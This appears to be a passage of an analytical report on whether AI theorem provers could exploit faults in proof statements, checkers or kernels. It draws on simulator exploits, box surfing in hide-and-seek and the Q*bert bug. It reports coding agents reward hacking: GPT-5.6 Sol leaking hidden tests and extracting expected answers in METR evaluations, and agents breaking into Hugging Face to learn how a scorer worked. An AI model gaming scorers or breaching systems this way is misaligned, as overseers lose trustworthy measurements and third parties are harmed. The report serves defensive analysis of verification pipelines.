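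One defence is to fix the statement before the search starts, and another is to have a judge compare each formal statement with the original. If the judge is a language model, it is another part that must be correct and that training can exploit. Human judges are slow. In the Yang–Mills case, five specialists needed two weeks for the theorem alone.

### When checker bugs become the larger risk

A rough calculation shows how the balance moves. Let e be the chance that a fixed statement has a fault that makes it easy to prove, and q the chance that one attempt triggers a checker bug that yields an accepted proof. For a theorem that the prover can't honestly prove, the risk from the statement is about e however long the search runs, provided the prover finds the fault. The risk from the checker is about qN after N attempts, as long as qN is small. The two are equal when

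N = e/q

If e is PutnamBench's 0.3% and q is an illustrative one in a billion, the two failures become equally likely at 3 million attempts per theorem. DeepSeek made 1,024 attempts per PutnamBench problem. At that number of attempts, the statement is about 3,000 times more likely than the checker to be at fault.

Now suppose experts review the statements until only one in 100,000 still contains such a fault. The two risks become equal at 10,000 attempts, close to the 8,192 per problem that DeepSeek made on miniF2F. Each statement needs review only once, while the risk from the checker rises with every attempt. If no attempt can reach a checker bug, q is zero and the statement remains the larger risk at any N.

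Both sides of the argument about small trusted bases can point to real cases. For a new benchmark, a model that formalizes its own problems, or a protocol whose specification covers only crashes, effort spent on statements will prevent far more false verifications than effort spent on the kernel. For a famous conjecture with a settled formal statement, effort spent on the kernel will prevent far more. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI thought in December 2025 that Lean users had thoroughly scrutinized the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. With the statement secure, most of the remaining risk in the 2026 proof is that the checkers mishandled its 17 million lines.

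## How far do exploited simulators and test environments predict what will happen to proof checkers?

People who expect models to break proof checkers often argue from examples in other kinds of training, as Max did when he bet that a bogus Lean proof would fool experts. There are many such examples, going back to the 1990s, but they come from simulated physics, video games and coding tests, which differ from a proof kernel in ways that affect how easily an optimizer finds a fault.

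### Evolved creatures and faulty physics

In 1994 Karl Sims designed virtual animals with an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the best ones and repeats the process. Some of the swimmers he evolved twitched small body parts very fast. His simulator advanced time in small steps and estimated each new position from the current motion, which worked well at ordinary speeds but built up errors at high ones. The errors from the twitching added energy that the creatures had not produced, and this drove them through the water. Some of his jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air.

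*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes first-hand accounts of searches that exploited simulators. In one, Nick Cheney's simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The force that pushed those cells back out moved the robots along.

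Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier, with low mechanical stress as one of the goals. Designs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero.

In a student competition the same year, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One neural network won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their record of the board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed.

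GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them, produced a "repaired" sorting program that always returned an empty list. The tests counted an empty list as sorted, as a weak sorting specification would. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test function then gave every candidate a perfect score.

These stories prove that a blind search can find software faults that the developers did not know about. They can't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprises and chose a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the simulations that ran without an exploit.

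### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment better documents when each strategy appeared. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%. After that, the seekers gained a point whenever they could see a hider and lost one whenever all the hiders were out of sight, and the hiders' score was the reverse. The agents got no reward for touching the objects.

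| Games played, roughly | New behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers climb in using ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

A seeker surfs by climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box, gripping it and pushing. The box moves with the seeker on top because the environment lets agents apply force to themselves even when they aren't touching the ground.

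Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. Surfing appeared about 270 million games after that, so anyone who had stopped 300 million games into training would have concluded that there was nothing left to find. The hypothetical training run in the earlier exploration calculation makes only 100 million attempts.

Surfing followed from a movement rule that the researchers had written, so it is more like a badly stated theorem than a kernel bug. Other tricks exploited the physics engine. According to the technology site Packt Hub, hiders used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upward by running a ramp at a wall at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, unless the researchers penalized agents for leaving the play area. OpenAI wrote in its post on the experiment that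 agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

Surfing became useful only after the hiders had taken the ramps away. Repairing a grading script can likewise make a new exploit useful. But the arms race between hiders and seekers also seems to have ended. Baker and colleagues think the environment probably allows no strategies beyond the six stages they saw, although they had previously been wrong about which stage was the last.

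### A bug that decades of players had missed

The closest precedent for a rare kernel bug comes from Q\*bert, an arcade game in which the player hops between platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play Atari games with a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s. In each round they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each copy play, and combined the 50 best into the next network. They ran the training three times for each of eight games.

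In Q\*bert, one network completed the first level and then jumped about, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, about 40 times the previous record of around 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play.

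People used the software for years without meeting the fault, and a search with no information about the code found it, as the argument about optimization pressure predicts. The experiment also gives a rough idea of how hard the bug was to find. Judging by the average scores, only one of the three Q\*bert training runs found it, and the finished network triggered it in 8 of 30 replays.

Another Q\*bert network repeatedly jumped off the platform so that an enemy would follow and die. Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought that the points for the kill earned back the lost life, which would make the strategy legal. In the later collection, which Chrabaszcz co-wrote, the explanation is a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. The score is the same under either explanation, so you can't tell from it whether a strategy is clever play or an exploit.

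### Coding agents and their scorers

The Q\*bert network started from random numbers with no prior knowledge of computer games, whereas language models can read a test, work out how the scorer operates and look for a way around it.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

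The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (95% range 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours |

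METR considers none of these figures robust, and it warns that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how much a model cheats. But the highest figure is the one that matters for training, because a developer who rewards whatever passes the scorer counts every cheat as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol has cheated on tests and has also helped Patrick Hulin find a soundness bug in Lean's kernel.

Models cheat most often where honest work fails. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a search for tasks that a model solves only some of the time, which mark the edge of its ability. On hard problems, frontier models tended to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. They differed in how often they did this and how far they took it, and some recognized that they were in a benchmark while they exploited it. The earlier growth equations give the same pattern for proofs, because a trick has its largest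 advantage on theorems that the model can't prove.

Impossible tasks are the extreme case. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. They looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them, and the break-in seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. A prover given a false theorem is in a similar position, because no valid proof exists.

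In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 20,111 agents from six frontier models worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests and told agents to write ABORT, with an explanation, if they could not complete the task, which gave honest agents an option other than failing.

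A plain pass-or-fail reward for proofs gives a model no credit for reporting that a theorem is false, since the report earns the same 0 as a failed proof. A developer could test a prover the same way by planting plausible false theorems, letting the model report them as false, and counting how many attempts do so and how many try to get around the checker. This test would catch a model that tries to cheat, whereas a canary catches only one that succeeds.

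All these rates are uncertain because researchers can count only the cheating they recognize. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) criticizes the common practice of having a language model read an agent's reasoning afterwards and judge whether the agent cheated.

### What proof checkers share with these environments

Proof checkers share the conditions that made the exploits possible. The acceptance rule stays the same across attempts, a developer can run a huge number of them, and an unintended success is rewarded as much as a real one. Those conditions are enough to make a reachable fault worth exploiting in any kind of software.

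Someone who notices an exploit can change the rule, but exploits are harder to notice in a proof checker. Feldt became suspicious because his designs were too good too early, and a Q\*bert score of nearly a million attracts attention. A bogus proof that the checker accepts scores 1, just as a real one does, so only a surprising theorem, such as the Collatz disproof, reveals the exploit.

### Approximate physics and exact logic

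A physics simulator always has some error because it calculates continuous motion in steps, and shortening the steps only makes the error smaller. A proof checker's kernel implements exact rules, which each proof either follows or doesn't, so a kernel with no soundness bugs is possible.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) compares the grader in an AI evaluation to a proof verifier, and notes that in July the agents attacked the grader first. A $\Pi_1$ claim, such as "this kernel never accepts a proof of False," is about every possible input, so a single counterexample refutes it and no amount of testing can establish it. A $\Sigma_1$ claim, such as "this theorem has a proof," needs only one example, the proof itself. The comparison is fair to the grader's role, but a grader's job is much harder to define. Logicians can state exactly what a kernel should accept, whereas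 nobody has an exact definition of solving a coding task in the intended way.

But a program can implement exact rules incorrectly. Like Cheney's simulator, kernels take shortcuts to save time, and many of their bugs are in those shortcuts, such as Rocq's fast evaluators and the C arithmetic in Lean's kernel. Feldt's overflow closely resembles the bug in which Lean's reference counter wrapped around after too many references.

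Lean's counter now stops at its limit, which removes that fault completely. Cheney's team only reduced the sinking, by adding damping, setting a larger minimum size for the creatures and adjusting the time steps, and the physics remained inexact.

### Graded scores and yes-or-no verdicts

Many simulator exploits grew gradually. A creature that twitches slightly faster gains slightly more speed from the simulator's error, so selection can improve the exploit step by step. In hide-and-seek, a seeker that glimpses a hider for a few steps scores more than one that never does. But a kernel rejects a near miss like any other failed proof, which is why an exploit with six unusual parts was so unlikely in the earlier calculation.

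Two of the older exploits did not depend on a score that rewarded partial progress. In Feldt's simulation, more force should mean more stress and a worse score until the stress value overflows, so the score would have led the search away from the fault. But the search found it almost at once, presumably because huge numbers are easy to produce. The five-in-a-row player needed only one strange move to win. A yes-or-no verdict therefore protects a checker only against exploits that take several unlikely steps.

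Developers can also give partial credit for proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a training method that scores each tactic as well as the whole proof. A tactic counts as verified if Lean does not mark it as an error, even if later steps fail. This helps a model learn from unfinished proofs, but the tactic scores depend on Lean's front end. In Lean 4.9.0 a failed `apply?` recorded no error, so a scheme like this could have rewarded the step behind DeepSeek's hollow proofs even in attempts that Lean rejected.

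Partial credit of this kind can lead a model towards faults in the front end. It helps much less with finding kernel bugs, because the kernel receives only the finished term.

### How close the faults are to ordinary use

Box surfing combined climbing ramps, gripping boxes and pushing, all of which the agents already did. The Q\*bert bug appeared just after the first level, which any competent player finishes. By contrast, the kernel bugs of 2026 mostly needed crafted input that no one would write while trying to prove something.

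Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici used real robots to test whether evolution would rediscover the textbook way of steering towards a light, but the robots often spun towards it instead. A very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while the textbook method required a delicate balance. A blind search tends to find whatever makes up the largest share of the possibilities, and malformed nested types make up almost none of the text that a prover writes.

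That reasoning, like the exploration arithmetic, applies much less well to a coding agent than to a model that sees only the verdict. The agents in the Hugging Face incident investigated the scorer, and an agent with Lean's source code could investigate the kernel in the same way. For such an agent, the coding environments are a better guide than the physics simulators.

Even so, a coding test is easier to cheat than a proof checker's kernel because it checks only a sample of a program's behaviour. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Every frontier agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller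 models.

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, although some of the gap must come from honest mistakes in combining features. A proof has no such gap because the kernel checks every step, so a model can't get a theorem about all numbers accepted by handling only a few of them.

### Which parts of a proof pipeline resemble a simulator

| Part of the pipeline | Closest precedent | Resemblance |
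| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem statement and definitions | GenProg's empty list; box surfing | Strong: the rule permits something its author did not intend |
| Grading script and server | GenProg's deleted answer files; GPT-5.6 Sol's use of hidden tests | Strong: ordinary software with no exact specification |
| Front end and tactics | The Q\*bert bug | Fairly strong: many features, some faults close to normal use, and partial credit if the developer wants it |
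| Compiled code and fast arithmetic | Feldt's overflow; Cheney's time steps | Partial: shortcuts can disagree with the definition, but developers can remove a mismatch completely |
| The kernel's logical rules | None close | Weak: exact rules, no partial credit, and known faults that mostly need crafted input |

Vamshi and Yang checked their proofs with Kimina Lean Server, which reuses a pool of running Lean processes to check many attempts. In the GenProg case, one candidate's tampering raised the scores of all the others because they shared the same files. Similarly, a metaprogram that altered a long-lived Lean process might change the verdict on later proofs, unless the server starts each attempt from a clean state. Vamshi and Yang report no such effect, but a developer could test for it by submitting a proof known to be invalid after every batch.

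DeepSeek's hollow proofs occurred in the front end and the grading script, where the analogy with simulators and test environments is strong. Nobody has confirmed a kernel exploit from ordinary training, and simulators are a poor guide to how long that will last. The behavior of capable agents that can read the kernel's source code and face a theorem that can't be proved is a better guide.

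## What makes a trusted base small: lines of code, or what an optimizer can reach?

Some kernels give an agent more source code to search than others, and people usually measure the difference in lines. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked Lean users how many lines they have to trust. Floris van Doorn guessed that the official kernel has about 20,000 lines and that the outside checkers lean4lean and nanoda have 6,000 to 8,000 each, including code that only prints terms. He warned that he was no great authority and that the boundary between the kernel and the rest of Lean isn't entirely sharp.

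Other systems have much shorter kernels, though the figures don't all count the same things:

| Kernel | Approximate length | What it builds in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metamath checkers | A few hundred lines for the shortest | Substitution; the axioms of the logic come from the proof library, so readers have to trust those too |
| HOL Light | 500 lines | Simple types, ten inference rules, and rules for defining constants and types |
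| Isabelle | Depends on where you stop counting | A general logic, on which users build others such as higher-order logic |
| nanoda, lean4lean | 6,000 to 8,000 lines each | Lean's full logic, with type levels, inductive types and computation |
| Lean's official kernel | 20,000 lines | The same logic |
| Rocq | Depends on whether you count the fast evaluators | Inductive types, recursive functions with a termination check, modules, fast arithmetic |

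Isabelle shows why the lines of code in a trusted base are hard to count. In an exchange with Ringer on the Isabelle mailing list, Lawrence Paulson pointed to a single file as the kernel, then added that everything loaded before that file is also part of the kernel, including "tonnes of basic library code".

Lean's official kernel has about 40 times as many lines of code as HOL Light's, but it doesn't necessarily have 40 times as many bugs, because some lines are much harder to get right than others.

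### Where the bugs gather

Even a very short kernel contains code that is hard to get right. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, reports in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that almost all implementation bugs in the HOL systems have involved renaming variables. For example, it is true that for every number y there is some x different from y. The logic lets a user replace y with any expression, including x. A kernel that simply put x in place of y would derive the false statement that some x is different from itself, so the kernel has to rename the original x first. In the 2012 exchange with Schmalz, Mark Adams wrote that most HOL systems, and perhaps all, have had errors in operations like this one.

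In larger kernels, bugs are concentrated in the more elaborate features. Lean's developers fixed eight definite soundness bugs between July and September 2026. Three involved inductive types: the unchecked phantom parameter, the clash over generated names, and the stored equality results that led the kernel to produce a bad recursor. The others involved type levels, modules, opaque declarations, the special treatment of propositions, and memory management. HOL Light's kernel lacks most of these features.

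Rocq's kernel has had repeated bugs in its guard check, which decides whether a recursive function terminates. Lean's front end translates recursive functions into uses of the recursor, so Lean's kernel doesn't need a guard check. But it does have to generate the recursor correctly, and that trusted code has had bugs too.

Lean's history suggests that adding features to a kernel is riskier than adding lines. Carneiro recalls that Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel partly because of the periodic news of unsoundness in Rocq, whose kernel had many interacting features. Lean 3 kept its kernel lean, and nobody reported a soundness bug in it. According to Carneiro, Lean 4 then added fast arithmetic, nested inductive types and built-in projections to the kernel for performance, and these changes introduced soundness bugs. Lean 3 had translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached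 the kernel, so a mistake in the translation would only have made the kernel reject the definition. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody searched Lean 3 for bugs with the models of 2026.

Rocq's kernel grew in the same way. A participant in *Understanding the Coq kernel*, a thread on the Rocq forum, explains that the developers added built-in integers mainly for speed, since the older logic could already simulate them. The critical bug in multiplication on 32-bit computers was in the code for these integers.

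### Paulson's case for simpler logics

After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Paulson asked on Machine Logic why so much of Lean is in the kernel. He answered that only systems with proof objects, the stored proof terms that Lean and Rocq use, seem to need this. Paulson (2026) had already argued in *Why not just use Lean?* that the terms waste memory. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so the terms are "unnecessary, but are kept anyway".

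The alternative is to derive complicated features from simple rules. Paulson (1997), in *A Fixedpoint Approach to (Co)Inductive and (Co)Datatype Definitions*, showed how to do this for inductive definitions. Suppose we want to define the even numbers by two rules: 0 is even, and if n is even, so is n + 2. For any set X of numbers, let F(X) be the set containing 0 and every n + 2 with n in X. A set is closed under the rules if F(X) ⊆ X. Now define E, the even numbers, as the intersection of all closed sets. Everything a user needs follows in a few steps:

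- **Induction.** E is contained in every closed set, by definition. To prove that all even numbers have some property, it is enough to show that the set of numbers with that property is closed.
- **The rules hold for E.** If X is closed, then E ⊆ X. Enlarging a set never removes anything from its image under F, so F(E) ⊆ F(X) ⊆ X. This is true for every closed X, so F(E) ⊆ E.
- **E contains nothing else.** Applying F to both sides of F(E) ⊆ E gives F(F(E)) ⊆ F(E), so F(E) is closed, and therefore E ⊆ F(E). Every even number is 0 or comes from a smaller one by the second rule.

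In HOL Light, a program outside the kernel carries out this derivation and returns all three results as theorems. *Inductive Definitions*, a set of notes on HOL Light, gives the program's length as about 380 lines, so moving it into the kernel would make the kernel about three quarters longer. A mistake in the program can make a definition fail but can't get a false theorem past the kernel. Inductive types, such as lists and trees, take quite a bit more work.

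The argument requires F to be monotone, meaning that a larger X never gives a smaller F(X). The rule "n is in E if n is not in E" isn't monotone, so the user can't prove monotonicity and the definition fails. The same danger arises with types in Lean and Rocq. Suppose a type Bad had a single constructor that took a function from Bad to False. Applying the function inside any value of Bad to that value would give False, which defines a function from Bad to False. The constructor would turn this function into a value of Bad, and applying the function to that value would prove False. Lean's kernel rules out such types with a test on the form of the definition. Paulson's approach replaces the test with a proof, which the kernel checks like any other.

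### Why the larger kernels exist

Paulson is right that a simple logic can do without most of what Lean's kernel contains, but proof objects alone don't explain why Lean's kernel is larger. Metamath stores complete proofs, and its checkers are among the shortest. The pressure for a larger kernel comes from storing proofs and also wanting them to be short. An LCF-style system can run a derivation of a million steps because it discards each step once it has produced the theorem. Storing all those steps would soon lead to enormous files. Lean and Rocq avoid this by having the kernel redo the computation whenever it checks the proof.

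To prove in Rocq that a large number is prime, someone can write a program that tests for primality, prove the program correct once, and let the kernel run it. The stored proof is little more than the name of the program and the number. Gonthier used this method to have the kernel check the many cases of the four-colour theorem. HOL Light's kernel evaluates almost nothing beyond replacing a function's variable with its argument, so code outside the kernel has to build up the result one step at a time through the inference rules.

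The drawback is that the kernel must decide whether two expressions compute to the same thing. Paulson calls this a heavy computational burden, and the code that does it has the largest group of bugs on Rocq's list. This tradeoff also matters for training, since a faster checker lets a developer make more attempts for the same money.

Lean's developers have partly accepted the case for simplicity. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a plan to renovate the official kernel, and Arthur Adjedj is carrying it out. He is also working on simpler kernels, so that people can check their specifications more easily.

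### The same kernel behind two doors

A kernel can check a proof object without running anything the proof's author wrote, because the proof is data. A line count doesn't capture this advantage. De Moura makes this point in his *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), in reply to suggestions that Lean should restrict metaprogramming. Despite such restrictions, an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or modify its memory, so he argues that the kernel has to reject bad declarations "on its own, in its own process".

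A bug is reachable if the person or model submitting a proof can supply an input that triggers it. Lean 4.33.0 fixed five definite soundness bugs, only two of which can be triggered through an exported file. A user who runs the old kernel alongside the submitter's code is therefore exposed to all five, while one who gives it only exported files is exposed to two, even though the kernel has the same number of lines in both cases.

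A short kernel whose code is all reachable can therefore be worse than a long one behind a narrow interface. Suppose kernels have one bug per 5,000 lines. A 20,000-line kernel then has four expected bugs, or 0.4 expected reachable bugs if a tenth of them are reachable. A 5,000-line kernel in which every bug is reachable has one expected reachable bug. Against a search strong enough to find any reachable bug, the earlier formula gives a 33% risk for the long kernel and 63% for the short one.

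| Kernel | Expected bugs | Share reachable | Expected reachable bugs | Risk under a strong search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 lines, narrow interface | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 5,000 lines, open interface | 1 | 100% | 1 | 63% |

HOL Light shows the same tension. Its kernel is one of the shortest, but users normally extend it by running their own OCaml code in the same session, and OCaml has ways around the protection that makes theorems safe. Makarius, one of Isabelle's main developers, argued on the Isabelle mailing list that even a kernel with a complete formal proof is unreliable if it sits in an unsafe environment where the user can "poke around arbitrarily". His proposed list of qualities for comparing LCF-style systems starts with size but also includes the programming language around the kernel and the safeguards on definitions.

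Isolation also has drawbacks. Lean 4.35.0 introduced the `lake check` command, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. This adds the exporter, the sandbox and the program that reads the exported file to the trusted base, although the sandbox matters less if the file really is plain data. De Moura also says the present method doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on rechecking only what has changed.

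An exported file can also contain things that the front end would never produce, such as the bad definition in the Collatz disproof. Allowing only ordinary source, without metaprograms, would therefore have made that bug harder to hit by accident. De Moura rightly objects that soundness can't rest on an untrusted program's refusal to build a bad term. Removing metaprograms can lower q, the chance that one attempt triggers a bug, but it won't stop someone who can deliver a term by another route.

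### What lies under every kernel

Line counts normally leave out the software that runs the kernel. Lean's official kernel depends on a C++ compiler, Lean's runtime for managing memory, and the GMP library for large numbers. These depend on the operating system and the processor.

Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the Collatz disproof to a small proof of False, found a fault in this layer in April 2026 and described it on his blog, To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, in the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Ten AI agents had written a compression library, lean-zip, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file of under 1 gigabyte gives back the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't assume the code was free of bugs, then told the agent to attack it.

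In 105 million runs over about 19 hours, the agent's 16 fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. But the library's unverified archive reader crashed on a file whose stated size was several exabytes, because the reader tried to allocate that much memory without checking the file's real size. The agent also found a fault in the Lean runtime. To hold n bytes of data, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, computing the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If a program tries to read 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, which is too small even for the 24-byte header. The runtime then copies the file's contents past the end of the reserved memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

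Gopinathan doesn't claim to have proved anything false this way. The kernel doesn't need to read an absurdly long file to check a term, so an exported proof probably couldn't reach the fault. But a metaprogram can read files, and it may share memory with the kernel. The overflowing reference counter was in the same trusted runtime, but a crafted proof could reach that fault and use it to prove False.

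The string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits found is even further from the kernel, because it matters only to proofs that use compiled evaluation, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. Accepting an SMT solver's answer without rechecking it adds the whole solver.

Hardware is different because its random errors don't repeat. A flipped bit in memory could turn a rejection into an acceptance, but a second run would almost certainly expose the mistake, and training can't build on a success that doesn't recur. A design fault in a processor, however, would give the same wrong answer every time, so a second run on the same kind of machine wouldn't help.

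### What a verified kernel changes

If people can't make a kernel short enough to trust by reading, they can prove it correct. The proof usually starts by giving the logic a meaning, normally in set theory, and showing that each inference rule preserves truth. It then shows that the program follows those rules, and sometimes that the compiled program does what the source code says. The proof can be any length, since a machine checks it. People only have to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses.

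| Kernel | What the proof covers | What is still trusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candle, a version of HOL Light | The logic, the kernel and its compilation to machine code | HOL4, which checked the proof; the model of the processor; the hardware |
| con-leche, for Lean | Everything the kernel accepts has a model in set theory | Lean's compiler, runtime and large-number library; the official kernel, which checked the proof |
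| con-ron, for Lean | A Rust program follows con-leche's checking algorithm | The Rust compiler and runtime; Aeneas, the tool that connects the Rust code to Lean |
| lean4lean | Part of Lean's logic; the consistency proof didn't cover inductive types in August 2026 | The uncovered part; Lean's compiler and runtime |
| MetaRocq, for Rocq | A type checker for Rocq's core logic | That computation in the logic always ends; the rule for which recursive functions terminate |

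Bugs can cluster in the parts of a checker that these proofs don't cover. lean4lean's copy of the phantom-parameter bug was in a part that its proof had not reached. De Moura thinks that finishing the proof, which he expected to take a few more months, would have exposed the bug. This is plausible, because nobody can prove that a faulty check is correct. MetaRocq's proof takes as given the termination rule that Rocq's kernel has repeatedly implemented wrongly.

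Verification doesn't have to make a kernel slow. De Moura reports that con-leche executes 69% as many instructions as the official kernel on the whole of mathlib, and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads. Verification also rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, however long the algorithm is, so a verified kernel's line count matters much less than the length of its specification and the quality of the compiler.

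Every proof of this kind rests on assumptions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Harrison therefore proved two weaker results about HOL Light. He used the full system to prove that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent, and added an axiom to prove that full HOL is consistent. Carneiro's 2019 consistency proof for Lean likewise assumes standard set theory and certain very large infinite sets. Con-leche's proof builds on the same model, so it also depends on that set theory, which very few mathematicians doubt.

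A more practical worry is that the prover that checked the correctness proof might have a bug. Harrison conceded that a soundness bug in HOL Light could have let it "prove" itself correct, but he thought it unlikely that a bug that had never shown up elsewhere would show up in that proof. His argument is strong when a person is writing an honest proof.

The argument is weaker for con-leche. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. A model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might end up using a kernel bug, and the official kernel had several that summer. Nothing suggests that this happened. The known bugs need strange, deliberately constructed input, and con-leche's proof is a single public project that people can inspect and recheck after every fix. One proof also gives far fewer chances to exploit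 a bug than millions of training attempts. But the argument now depends on public scrutiny of the proof, because we can't assume that its author would not exploit a bug.

According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and mathlib communities checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by running the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and other checkers on an exported copy, so that no code in the 17 million lines of source could interfere. Their statement, reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that dozens of people compiled the source and got the same exported file. It also treats the formal proofs behind con-leche and con-ron as a guarantee that, if set theory is consistent, neither checker will accept a wrong proof. That is true of the algorithm, but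 de Moura calls con-leche "not bulletproof" because the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program may still have bugs.

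## Can several independent checkers replace one small one?

In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura argued that no single kernel will withstand the pressure AI puts on it, and that the defence is to have several independent ones. A false proof would then have to get past all of them. This suits Lean, whose logic is too rich for a kernel of a few hundred lines. Hindustan Times gave the usual reason for confidence in this approach, that a bug in one version of the kernel "is unlikely to be present in another". How much protection this gives depends on how the kernels' bugs are related and on whether anyone is looking for them.

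### Multiplying small chances

Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt produces a false proof that the first kernel accepts, and q₂ the same chance for the second kernel. If the kernels' faults are independent, the chance that one attempt gets past both is q₁ × q₂. If q₁ and q₂ are both one in a billion, the product is one in a billion billion. Ten billion attempts would get about ten false proofs past either kernel alone, but the chance of getting even one past both would be about one in 100 million.

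If the faults are related, the second factor is much larger. The chance that both kernels accept a false proof is q₁ × c, where c is the chance that the second accepts a false proof that the first has accepted. Suppose the kernels share some mistakes, so that the second also accepts 1% of the false proofs that the first accepts. The joint chance is then one in 100 billion, ten million times higher than under independence, and the chance that at least one of ten billion attempts succeeds is about 10%.

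Deliberate search weakens the protection in another way. Anyone can download the main Lean kernels and run them separately, so an attacker can look for a hole in one and then in another. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a hole, finding one in each of two kernels takes about two billion attempts, because the attempts needed for each kernel add instead of multiplying. The attacker still has to build one proof that uses both holes, which may be impossible for a given pair.

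If the reward requires both kernels to accept, a model in training will at first find it harder to learn an exploit, because fooling only one kernel earns no reward. But once an attempt fools both, training reinforces the whole exploit, and later attempts no longer have to fool each kernel by chance.

Against a search strong enough to find any reachable bug, the number that matters is the chance that each kernel has one. With λ expected reachable bugs per kernel, that chance is 1 − e^(−λ), so for k independent kernels:

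P(every kernel has a reachable bug) = (1 − e^(−λ))^k

| Expected reachable bugs in each kernel | One kernel | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| 1 | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

These figures rest on the pessimistic assumption that an attacker can always combine the bugs in one proof, and on the optimistic assumption that the kernels share no bugs. If a tenth of the expected bugs in the last row were common to every kernel, the risk would never fall below about 1%, however many kernels a developer added.

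Extra kernels therefore help most when each kernel is good. At the earlier illustrative rate of one bug per 5,000 lines, with every bug reachable, a 500-line kernel has a 10% chance of containing a bug and a 7,000-line kernel has a 75% chance. It would take nine independent 7,000-line kernels to bring the chance that all of them contain a bug below 10%. If only a tenth of the bugs are reachable, because the kernels read only exported files, a 7,000-line kernel has a 13% chance of containing a reachable bug, and the chance that two independent kernels both contain one is less than 2%. Since nobody can write a 500-line kernel for Lean's full logic, two or three longer ones behind a narrow interface may be the best option for Lean users.

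### How independent are separately written programs?

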